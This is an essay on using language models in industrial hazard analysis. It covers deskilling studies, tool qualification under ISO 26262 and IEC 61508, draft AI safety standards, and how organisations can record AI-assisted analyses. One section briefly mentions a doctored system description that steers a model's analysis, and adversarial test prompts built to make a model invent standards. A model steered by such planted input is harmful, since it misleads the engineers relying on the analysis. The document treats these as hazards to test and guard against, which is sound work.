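No published study appears to have measured whether safety analysts lose skill by working with a model. The best-known evidence about experts comes from medicine. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and from then on they switched it on or off depending on the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) checked how often 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 examinations, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

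| Period | Software | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | Not yet introduced | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, the doctors' detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

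However, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the same time, in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), thinks the heavier workload might explain the result. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The last row of the table fits that explanation, because such software usually raises detection by about 8 points, yet the doctors found no more with it than they had before its introduction.

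The drop was also larger where the starting rate was higher, both between men and women and across centres. The five women's rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, and the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. We would expect this pattern if the high starting rates had been partly luck, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge for the centres.

Even if the software did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Budzyń and colleagues try to rule out other changes over time by arguing that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. The same argument is a reason to doubt that the doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. The difference matters for a safety team because people can regain focus far more quickly than a lost skill.

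### Learners who ask and learners who delegate

Controlled experiments with beginners have produced results that look contradictory at first. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with GPT-4o and some without. Those with AI averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company that published the research. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people need most when they check a model's code. Using AI did not save a significant amount of time. The Decoder reports that the engineers without AI ran into more errors and apparently learned from them.

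Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 students 35 minutes to study a technical topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Some students could use AI, mainly GPT-4o, and about 70 percent of them did. In a test without AI immediately afterwards, the group without access scored 56.3 percent, and the group with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, the group with access was still 3.9 points ahead.

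The two results are easier to reconcile when we consider how people used the AI. Most of Contractor and Reyes' AI users worked with it, typically by asking it to explain things. Only 9 percent had it do the work, and their essays were better at first, but a week later, without AI, their advantage was gone. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, engineers who asked conceptual questions scored 65 percent or more, while those who had the AI write the code scored below 40 percent, according to InfoQ (2026). But people chose how to use the AI, so keener learners may have asked more questions. Also, probably fewer than ten students in Contractor and Reyes' study had the AI do the work.

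*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises a larger experiment that avoids this problem because the researchers decided what the AI would do. Bastani and colleagues had about 1,000 school students practise mathematics with plain GPT-4, a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or no AI. Compared with students who had no AI, those using plain GPT-4 scored 48 percent higher in practice but 17 percent lower in a later exam. Those using the hint version scored 127 percent higher in practice, with no detectable loss in the exam.

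A better model doesn't solve the problem. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems, some with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the correct solutions. They removed the assistant after 11 problems. In the larger of two such experiments, people who had used it solved 71 percent of the last three problems, compared with 77 percent for people who had never had it. Among those who had used it, people who had mostly asked for answers solved 65 percent, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints. People don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the difference reflects missed practice and perhaps impatience. Fan cites a longer study by Barcaui, in which 120 people took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 points lower.

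Contractor and Reyes gave students with and without AI the same 35 minutes, and those with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading. A company that uses the model to shorten the schedule takes away the time its analysts would have used to learn.

Patent lawyers may be the closest comparison, since they must imagine how someone could get around the wording of a claim. Contractor and Reyes report that in a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Google took part in the research, according to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. If safety engineers are similar, companies should worry more about their beginners than their experts.

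### Better at finding harms afterwards

A model can also leave beginners better at spotting problems. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 42 people, recruited at Google, who build prototypes with language models. Many had never done this kind of analysis. They first spent up to ten minutes alone listing the harms that an email summariser could cause. Then they analysed a filter for toxic comments, using either a written guide or one of two versions of Farsight, in which a model suggests uses, the people affected and possible harms. Finally, they all analysed an article summariser alone.

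People who had used the two versions of Farsight listed 2.42 and 3.00 more harms on average than they had at the start. Those who had used the written guide instead listed 0.14 fewer, so practice alone doesn't explain the gain. At first most people looked for harms by thinking about how the product could fail, but after using Farsight more of them thought about who would use or misuse it.

This is the only one of these experiments that tested something close to hazard analysis. Its final test came in the same session, so it can't show whether the gain lasted. The extra harms may also have been padding. Average severity and likelihood ratings did not change, but the raters barely agreed (kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so the ratings are weak evidence either way.

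Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, want to open STPA to software developers without safety training. For an example app that recommends hiking trails, they used GPT-4o to identify 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars, then merged them into 50. Developers who would otherwise do no hazard analysis have no skill to lose, so the model probably helps them. But Hong and colleagues warn that untrained developers may produce a more superficial analysis, and they did not test the method with any such developers.

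Their own example shows why the warning is needed. One of the 50 hazards is that the app recommends trails in dangerous conditions, which could get a hiker killed. The three they design safeguards for are poor personalisation, the lack of a central dashboard and the lack of a way to withdraw consent. They deliberately look beyond physical harm and may have chosen these three only as illustrations, but a trained analyst would start with the dangerous trail recommendations.

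Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, adds that most of ChatGPT's wrong results for the communications satellite would have looked reasonable to people without training. Getting two acceptable hazards took 22 rounds of correction and about two hours of an expert's time. Thomas estimates that a motivated beginner needs one to three rounds and 10 to 20 minutes of the expert's time. A current model would need far less correction, but correcting it still wouldn't train an analyst, whereas a beginner who gets something wrong goes back to the handbook, finds related mistakes and does better on the next system.

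### What safety staff worry about

Many practitioners share these concerns. Wolters Kluwer's *Workplace safety leaders are adopting AI, but warn guardrails are needed* (2026) reports a survey of 1,053 people in the United States who work in safety, operations or risk management. Sixty-five percent named over-reliance as a key risk. Twenty percent said their organisation used AI extensively in its safety programme, and another 62 percent said it made moderate or limited use of AI. Wolters Kluwer sells safety software and ran the survey with the National Safety Council, a non-profit. The company has little reason to exaggerate concern about over-reliance, but it has a clear commercial interest in publicising another of the survey's findings, that more than 80 percent call their organisations ready for AI.

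The survey doesn't show that anyone has lost skill. "Over-reliance" could also mean trusting a single wrong answer, and people can worry about something that never happens. Jamieson's comparison of a risk assessment to a student's dissertation is more specific, and Jamieson has built AI tools for HAZOP. In *Preliminary Findings of Practitioner's Perspectives on AI Adoption in Engineering Processes*, O'Neil, Lock and colleagues (2025) studied the views of engineers in Britain and the United States, hoping to motivate safety specialists to learn how to assess proposed uses of AI, a new skill in addition to their existing ones.

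### Which skills are worth keeping?

Losing some skills is acceptable. Calculators have made us slower at mental arithmetic, but Ibrahim and colleagues explain that few people mind because calculators are very reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. Formatting a worksheet is also a narrow skill in which mistakes usually do little harm, and models come close to being reliable enough at it. Searching for hazards meets none of these three conditions.

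A company could easily not notice its analysts getting worse at searching for hazards. With Siddique's assumed values, if the share of hazards an analyst finds alone dropped from 85 to 50 percent, the model-first result would drop only from 68 to 67 percent, so the worksheet would look almost the same. The loss would become obvious only when the analyst had to work without the model, or on a plant whose drawings are wrong.

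The loss would show sooner in the human-first workflow. With the same values, the result falls below the original 85 percent once the analyst's own share is under about 78 percent, so a loss of seven points would cancel the whole benefit of the model. The exact figure depends on the assumed values, but the human-first workflow guarantees only that analysts do no worse than they would alone today, so they can still do worse than they would have done alone five years ago.

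A manager can't judge an analyst's skill from work done with a model. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, but whether or not that explains the gap, the results of those who asked overstated what they could do without AI.

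### Practice, order and questions

Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that seemed absurd, to give them a simulator. An analyst could likewise analyze one part of every system without a model. But people need feedback to learn, and feedback on a new design comes from incidents, which may take years to happen. Old designs with known incidents are better practice because the analyst can find out the same day what they missed.

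Nobody knows how much unaided practice analysts need to keep their skill. The Polish doctors still did 47 percent of their examinations without the software after its introduction. If the software caused the drop in detection, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Bainbridge noted that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in. By that reasoning, a company should spend more on practice as models improve, even though managers will see less need for it.

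For beginners, the most useful rule is probably to do the work before the model does. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues with 968 people, who practised empathic communication themselves while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. A trainee analyst could write the rows for the heater, and the model could then object to them. A senior analyst should also review the objections, because the trainee can't yet tell which are good.

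The hint experiment supports tools that ask questions instead of answering them, but the questions must not be too vague. Fan reports that Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback over a semester. Students who received direct advice had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who received only prompts to reflect, and a mixture of the two worked best. Revising isn't the same as learning, but a trainee who doesn't know what to do with a question won't learn much from it. For a beginner, "Have you considered the sensors?" is too vague. A better question is "Where in the tank is the water hottest, and where is the thermometer?", because it shows the trainee where to look but still leaves them to find the problem.

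*Prototype of a Generative AI-Based Analogy Application for Human Error Case Analysis* (Fujiwara, Banno and Okada, 2026) presents a set of ChatGPT-5.2 prompts meant to develop accident analysts' own thinking. Six safety practitioners rated the resulting written analyses of 121 industrial accidents, and the prompts got full marks on six of eight measures in every case. But nobody tested whether using the tool made analysts better at working without it. A company that buys such a tool for training should test its staff without it before and after the training, as the Farsight researchers did.

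These remedies protect the analysts' skill, but the company's understanding also depends on who does the thinking. Fan cites early evidence that firms adopting AI hire fewer juniors. A contractor who understands the heater takes that knowledge away when the contract ends. The company should give the search for causes to someone who will still work there when the tank needs replacing.

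## How can an organisation show that its AI-assisted analysis is sound?

An independent assessor can't tell from a hazard worksheet how much thought went into it. Siddique gives the example of two FMEA tables that look identical. At one company, engineers did all the reasoning and a model tidied the text, while at the other, a model listed the failures and engineers accepted them without looking for more. Suppose neither company's table for the water heater mentions the thermometer. An analyst at the first company may have inspected the tank and found the thermometer in the right place, while nobody at the second company thought of it.

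Most organisations in Wolters Kluwer's survey already use AI in their safety programmes, so assessors will have to deal with it, even though some specialists would keep model-written analysis out of safety work for now. Hildebrandt, for example, writes in *From Guardrails to Workflows* that problems with transparency and consistency currently rule out AI-generated material in safety-critical domains.

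### Qualifying the tool

Safety standards already have a procedure for software tools that might be wrong. Because a bug in a tool such as a compiler can put a fault into a car's brakes, Part 8 of ISO 26262, the carmakers' standard, requires a company to work out how much confidence it needs in each tool. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes the steps. The company treats the tool as a black box and considers each use of it separately. It asks whether an error in the tool could cause or hide a dangerous fault, and then how likely someone is to catch the error.

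| Could a tool error affect safety? | Confidence that someone catches it | Tool confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| No | – | 1 |
| Yes | High | 1 |
| Yes | Medium | 2 |
| Yes | Low | 3 |

A tool at level 1 needs no qualification. For levels 2 and 3, the company can point to successful earlier use, evaluate how the maker developed the tool, test the tool itself, or choose one developed under a safety standard. The standard favours the last two methods for the most dangerous hazards. In the 2021 paper, a set of test cases was used to qualify a tool that detects rule violations.

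IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts tools by what they produce. Under Part 3, which covers software, class T3 tools contribute to the code that runs in the product, as a compiler does. Class T2 tools test or verify, so they can miss a fault but not create one. Class T1 tools do neither. For T2 and T3, the company must assess how much it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail. For T3, it also needs evidence that the tool works as documented.

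A model that drafts hazard lists fits badly into these classes. If its draft leaves out the stuck switch, nobody writes the requirement for a separate cut-out, and the cut-out never gets built. A company could still argue that the model belongs in T1 and needs no evidence, because the standard's examples of T1 include text editors and tools that support requirements work without generating code.

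ISO 26262 is better because it covers consequences, and it works well for a model that transcribes what people say. If the designer says "sixty" and the model writes "sixteen", anyone with the recording can show the error, and the company can count such errors in 500 recorded sentences.

When the AI works as a drafter, the result depends almost entirely on who catches its errors. A company could state that an engineer reviews every row, claim high confidence in that review, and end up at level 1, where it needs no further evidence. That claim is weak for hazards missing from the draft, because Skitka's students often overlooked events that their aid did not announce. The company should at least support the claim with a drill in which reviewers try to restore deleted hazards.

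Without such evidence, a cautious company would put the drafter at level 3. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) similarly says that several of the tools used to train and test machine learning systems may end up at level 2 or 3, because their errors are hard to detect by other means.

The company then has to test the drafter, for example on old systems with known hazards. To show with 95 percent confidence that the model finds at least 95 percent of such hazards, the company would need a test in which the model finds 59 out of 59, because a model that finds exactly 95 percent would pass by luck with a probability of only

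0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%.

The model's training data must not have included the incident reports, and the result applies only to hazards like those in the test. The company would also have to repeat the test when the vendor updates the model.

### What the draft standards add

The specification ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 is meant to cover this kind of tool. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute, its scope includes AI that people use to design, develop and verify safety functions, as well as AI inside the product. DIN lists it as a planned document, and Siddique cites it as a 2026 committee draft, a stage at which national standards bodies can still ask for changes. Part 3 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, gives examples of application, and the comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

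Annex C of Part 1 deals with AI-based software tools. According to Siddique, it treats a tool's output as either correct or incorrect, and the next question is whether people can catch the errors. Siddique objects that such definitions do not count a plausible but incomplete hazard list as a malfunction, even though the list can make the reviewer worse at seeing what is missing. The annex also assumes a single workflow, in which the AI generates and a human reviews.

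A standard could easily close part of this gap by defining a missing hazard as a tool error. The company would then have to show how likely its reviewers are to notice one. The rest is harder to close because tool qualification assesses whether people catch the tool's errors, but not whether they would have found more hazards if they had never seen its output.

Some specialists are sceptical for other reasons. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, describes 22440 as much more detailed than the report that preceded it, but gives a quick "no" on whether code developed by a language model can satisfy the current standards. That answer is about code that runs in the product. It does not settle whether a model may help write a hazard list, because the list isn't executed and people can still correct it.

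The railways have taken a smaller step. *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment that the European standards body CENELEC circulated in April 2026, adds no new requirements but notes that AI can appear in tools of all three classes, T1 to T3. It advises companies to record the versions of any models, data sets and outside services that a tool relies on, and perhaps to keep local copies in case the tool becomes unavailable. This advice is worth following for hazard analysis, because a company that can't tell which model produced a row of its analysis can't reuse its test results for that model.

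### Qualifying the workflow

Siddique wants companies to qualify the workflow as well as the tool, and proposes that assessors ask three questions:

- Which workflow did the team use for each activity?
- If the model went first, is it good enough to meet the break-even condition?
- Where did each safety claim come from?

Software can provide most of the evidence about workflow. If it hides the model's list until the analyst has submitted their own, the assessor can use the times in the log to check that the analyst submitted their list before seeing the model's. The assessor still has to talk to people, because the analyst may have asked another chatbot beforehand, and the log wouldn't record that.

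The break-even question is much harder to answer because nobody has measured the values in the formula for safety analysts. A company that reports "our model finds 86 percent" without a test on comparable systems is guessing. If a company doesn't know the answer, as is usually the case today, it should say so and explain why it let the model go first.

A record of where each claim came from can easily mislead when an analyst and a model find the same hazard. Suppose the analyst finds 85 of 100 hazards and the model, working separately, finds 65. If they miss hazards independently, about 55 are on both lists, and the merged list has 95. If the software keeps the model's wording for duplicates, 65 of the 95 rows will look like the model's work, although only ten came from the model alone. An assessor might conclude that people had merely edited the model's draft. The record should therefore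 show which hazards both found.

Many engineers will reasonably object that all this adds paperwork without a proven measure of quality. No study has tested whether companies that qualify their workflows find more hazards, and filling in forms takes time away from analysing the heater. A company could also write "human-first" on every page without changing how it works.

The objection is strong against a long questionnaire but weak against records that the software makes automatically, such as times, model versions and the original text of each list. These records take the analyst no effort to keep, and they let an assessor catch some false claims, such as an "independent" list that the analyst submitted ten minutes after opening the draft. A company's own drill result is the only measure of quality it can obtain now, so it makes sense to spend the remaining effort there.

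### Hazards of the review itself

Hazard analysis can also help identify what might go wrong in an assisted workflow. In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) applied STPA to engineers' use of a language model and found risks both in the tool's behaviour and in how people interact with it.

The review of the water heater's draft shows how such an analysis might go. The reviewer takes the place of the controller, and the loss is a scald that the company could have prevented. Checking the reviewer's actions against STPA's four types gives:

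- The reviewer does not approve a real hazard, the stuck switch, because no switch has stuck so far.
- The reviewer approves a list that lacks the misleading thermometer.
- The reviewer approves the list before the fitter has said where the thermometer is.
- The reviewer stops searching too soon, once every row of the draft has a tick.

The next step is to look for causes. A reviewer might stop too soon because the software shows "100 percent reviewed" once every row is ticked. A simple safeguard would be to have the progress bar count the heater parts and signals the reviewer has examined, instead of the rows the model wrote.

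Zafar and colleagues propose validating the model's output and training engineers, but they say the effectiveness of these measures still needs to be tested. Training alone is unlikely to be enough, since it did not reduce omission errors among the students in Skitka's study. Changing the progress bar would probably do more to prevent missed hazards than another training course.

### An STPA tool that analyses itself

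Tetteh and colleagues had an STPA tool analyse its own design. The controllers include the language model, the automatic checks, the export function and the engineer. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model, a model version that changes silently between runs, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. They derived eight rules for the tool's machinery from such hazards. Another 21 rules cover what the model writes. For example, it must not invent standards.

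Several features of the tool would help an assessor, though each has a weakness.

The tool creates a slot for every possible unsafe control action, so an assessor can see that the model skipped none. In its self-analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 filled all 156 slots and marked none "not applicable". Some of these entries may be filler, since even the simple water heater has a harmless slot. Wrongly marking a slot "not applicable" is more dangerous. When replies from a DeepSeek model broke off in eight slots, the tool recorded them as "not applicable" and noted the failure in its records. A reader who sees only the worksheet could mistake a broken reply for a considered judgement that there is no hazard. The tool should mark these slots "not analysed".

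The rules also require the model to stop after each stage and prompt the engineer for anything to add, remove or explain in more detail. The model must invite challenges by listing areas where it may have missed something. This is better than an "approve" button, but Tetteh and colleagues ran the self-analysis in a batch mode that needs no engineer, so it didn't show how people respond to the prompts.

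For every run, the tool saves the model's name, the settings and the rules in force, and it logs every call. By default, the log stores only a hash of each prompt and reply, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes if the text is altered. This protects confidential designs and still lets an assessor confirm that a saved reply is genuine, but the assessor can't use the hash to read a reply that the company has deleted. For a safety file, the company should turn on the option that keeps the full text.

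The tool blocks the export of an analysis that contains errors, but engineers can easily get around this. The software records their justification for overriding the block but accepts any text that isn't blank, even "ok". It also always writes an ordinary text version so that the engineer can repair the analysis, and anyone with that version can pass it on without fixing the errors.

### Does the tool find more hazards?

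To test the 21 writing rules, Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to elicit bad behaviour from a model, such as citing a standard that doesn't exist. They graded each reply 0, 1 or 2 for safety. The average rose from 1.03 without rules to 1.85 with them, and the share of fully safe replies rose from 10 to 80 percent. A general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference (1.05). Adding the eight machinery rules also made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because a single reply doesn't involve logs or exports.

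This study is good evidence that specific instructions make a model follow good STPA practice, but it doesn't show whether they help anyone find more hazards. No engineers took part, and no expert independently scored the replies. The same team wrote the rules and decided what counted as safe, so the score partly measures how closely the model followed that team's rules. A model could admit its limits, invent nothing and score 2, but still miss the thermometer.

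The self-analysis has a similar problem, because the two Claude models may have been repeating their instructions. The 26 rules they recovered included all eight about machinery, but their instructions already contained the rules, and seven of the eight were directions to raise the matching unsafe control action. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because a weaker pair of models raised more of the eight rules without any instructions (4.7 on average) than with all of them (3.0). Still, an assessor should treat the self-analysis as a useful list of things to check, not as proof that the tool is sound.

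### Autonomy, impact and observability

A company can't examine every use of a model this closely, so it needs a way to decide which ones deserve the effort. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) classify uses by how much harm an error could do, how independently the model works, and how well people can observe what the model produced. In a German summary, they call this the IAO taxonomy, for impact, autonomy and observability. A team might apply it to three roles as follows.

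| Role | Autonomy | Impact of an error | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe | Low: people supply the content | Medium: a wrong number can hide a hazard | High while the speakers are in the room, low a week later |
| Devil's advocate | Medium: the model chooses its objections, people decide | Low for a bad objection, high if the team reads silence as approval | High for each objection, low for those it failed to raise |
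| Drafter | High: the model writes the list, people review it | High: a missing hazard gets no safeguard | High for each row, low for missing rows |

Observability is the most useful of the three for hazard analysis, because it separates errors that people can see from those they can't. The ratings also depend on the workflow. If an analyst finishes their own list before opening the model's, anyone can see which of the analyst's hazards the model missed.

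*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar scheme without observability. It combines four levels of autonomy, from "assisted" to "fully automated", with three levels of impact to give four levels of risk. Documentation support is a minimal risk and only needs a person to check that the output is plausible. A design review assistant is a low risk and needs continuous monitoring. Automatic generation of requirements is a medium risk, so the company must validate it before use and keep a person in the loop.

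The three roles in the table resemble these examples, but the scheme seems too lenient for hazard analysis. Otten and colleagues reserve minimal risk for errors with no effect on the system, and a company that puts its scribe in that category will not worry about an error like "sixteen". They also compare autonomy, meaning how far a person can still step in and correct the model, to controllability in car safety. Even a reviewer who is free to correct anything in a draft can't correct an omission they haven't noticed.

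Both schemes help a company decide where to look first. It could use light checks for the scribe, such as reading rows aloud, and focus most of its drills and records on the drafter. Thomas and Wagner also warn against unwarranted rejection, so a high rating should lead to better checks rather than an automatic ban.

### What the signature covers

Someone has to take responsibility for the finished analysis. A model can't, and its vendor usually can't either, because the vendor doesn't know details of the system such as a thermometer in the wrong place. The lead analyst should sign for the content, including every row the model produced. The independent assessor should sign only for the assessment. An assessor who fills gaps in the worksheet becomes one of its authors, and someone else then has to assess it.

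A signature under the word "reviewed" commits the analyst to very little. More specific statements are harder to sign without thinking, and the logs can contradict some of them:

- I submitted my own list before I opened the model's.
- I went through every part and signal in the description and looked for hazards missing from both lists.
- I can explain every safeguard without the worksheet.

The analyst can't honestly sign these statements without enough time. Siddique argues that cutting the hours for an analysis is itself a safety-critical decision. If so, the manager who sets the hours should sign for them, and the record should show planned and actual hours. It would also be sensible to require a second person's signature whenever someone overrides a failed check.

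### A record for one hazard

The record below shows how a team could document one row of the water heater's worksheet. The team used a human-first workflow but did not show the analyst's list to the model, so the list could not anchor the model's output.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the hazard? | Water leaves the tank above 90 degrees because the controller provides the enable signal for too long while the thermometer reads low |
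| What did the analyst write first? | Monday, 11:20: "Signal lasts too long when the incoming water is at 60 degrees." Nothing about the thermometer |
| Who proposed the new cause? | The model, Monday, 14:05: "The thermometer may not measure the hottest water." The log gives the model's version, settings and full reply |
| Who had seen what? | The model had seen the system description only. The analyst opened its reply after submitting their own list. The fitter had seen neither list |
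| What did people find out? | Tuesday: the fitter said that the replacement thermometer sits near the bottom of the tank, and took a photograph |
| What changed? | The analyst added the location and corrected the drawing. The model had proposed that an operator check the temperature daily. The analyst replaced this with an automatic cut-out that has its own sensor at the top |
| Who accepted it? | The lead analyst, Wednesday, after reading both original versions and looking at the photograph |
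| When must someone look again? | If anyone replaces the tank, the thermometer or the cut-out |

The software can fill in the times, versions and original wording. People only have to write what they found out, what they changed and why, which should take a few minutes. If a plant's analysis has thousands of rows, the company could keep the full record for hazards that could kill someone and rely on the software's log for the rest.

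An assessor can then pick a few rows and check them against evidence outside the worksheet. For this row, the assessor would compare the photograph with the tank and ask the lead analyst to explain, with the worksheet closed, why the cut-out needs a sensor at the top.
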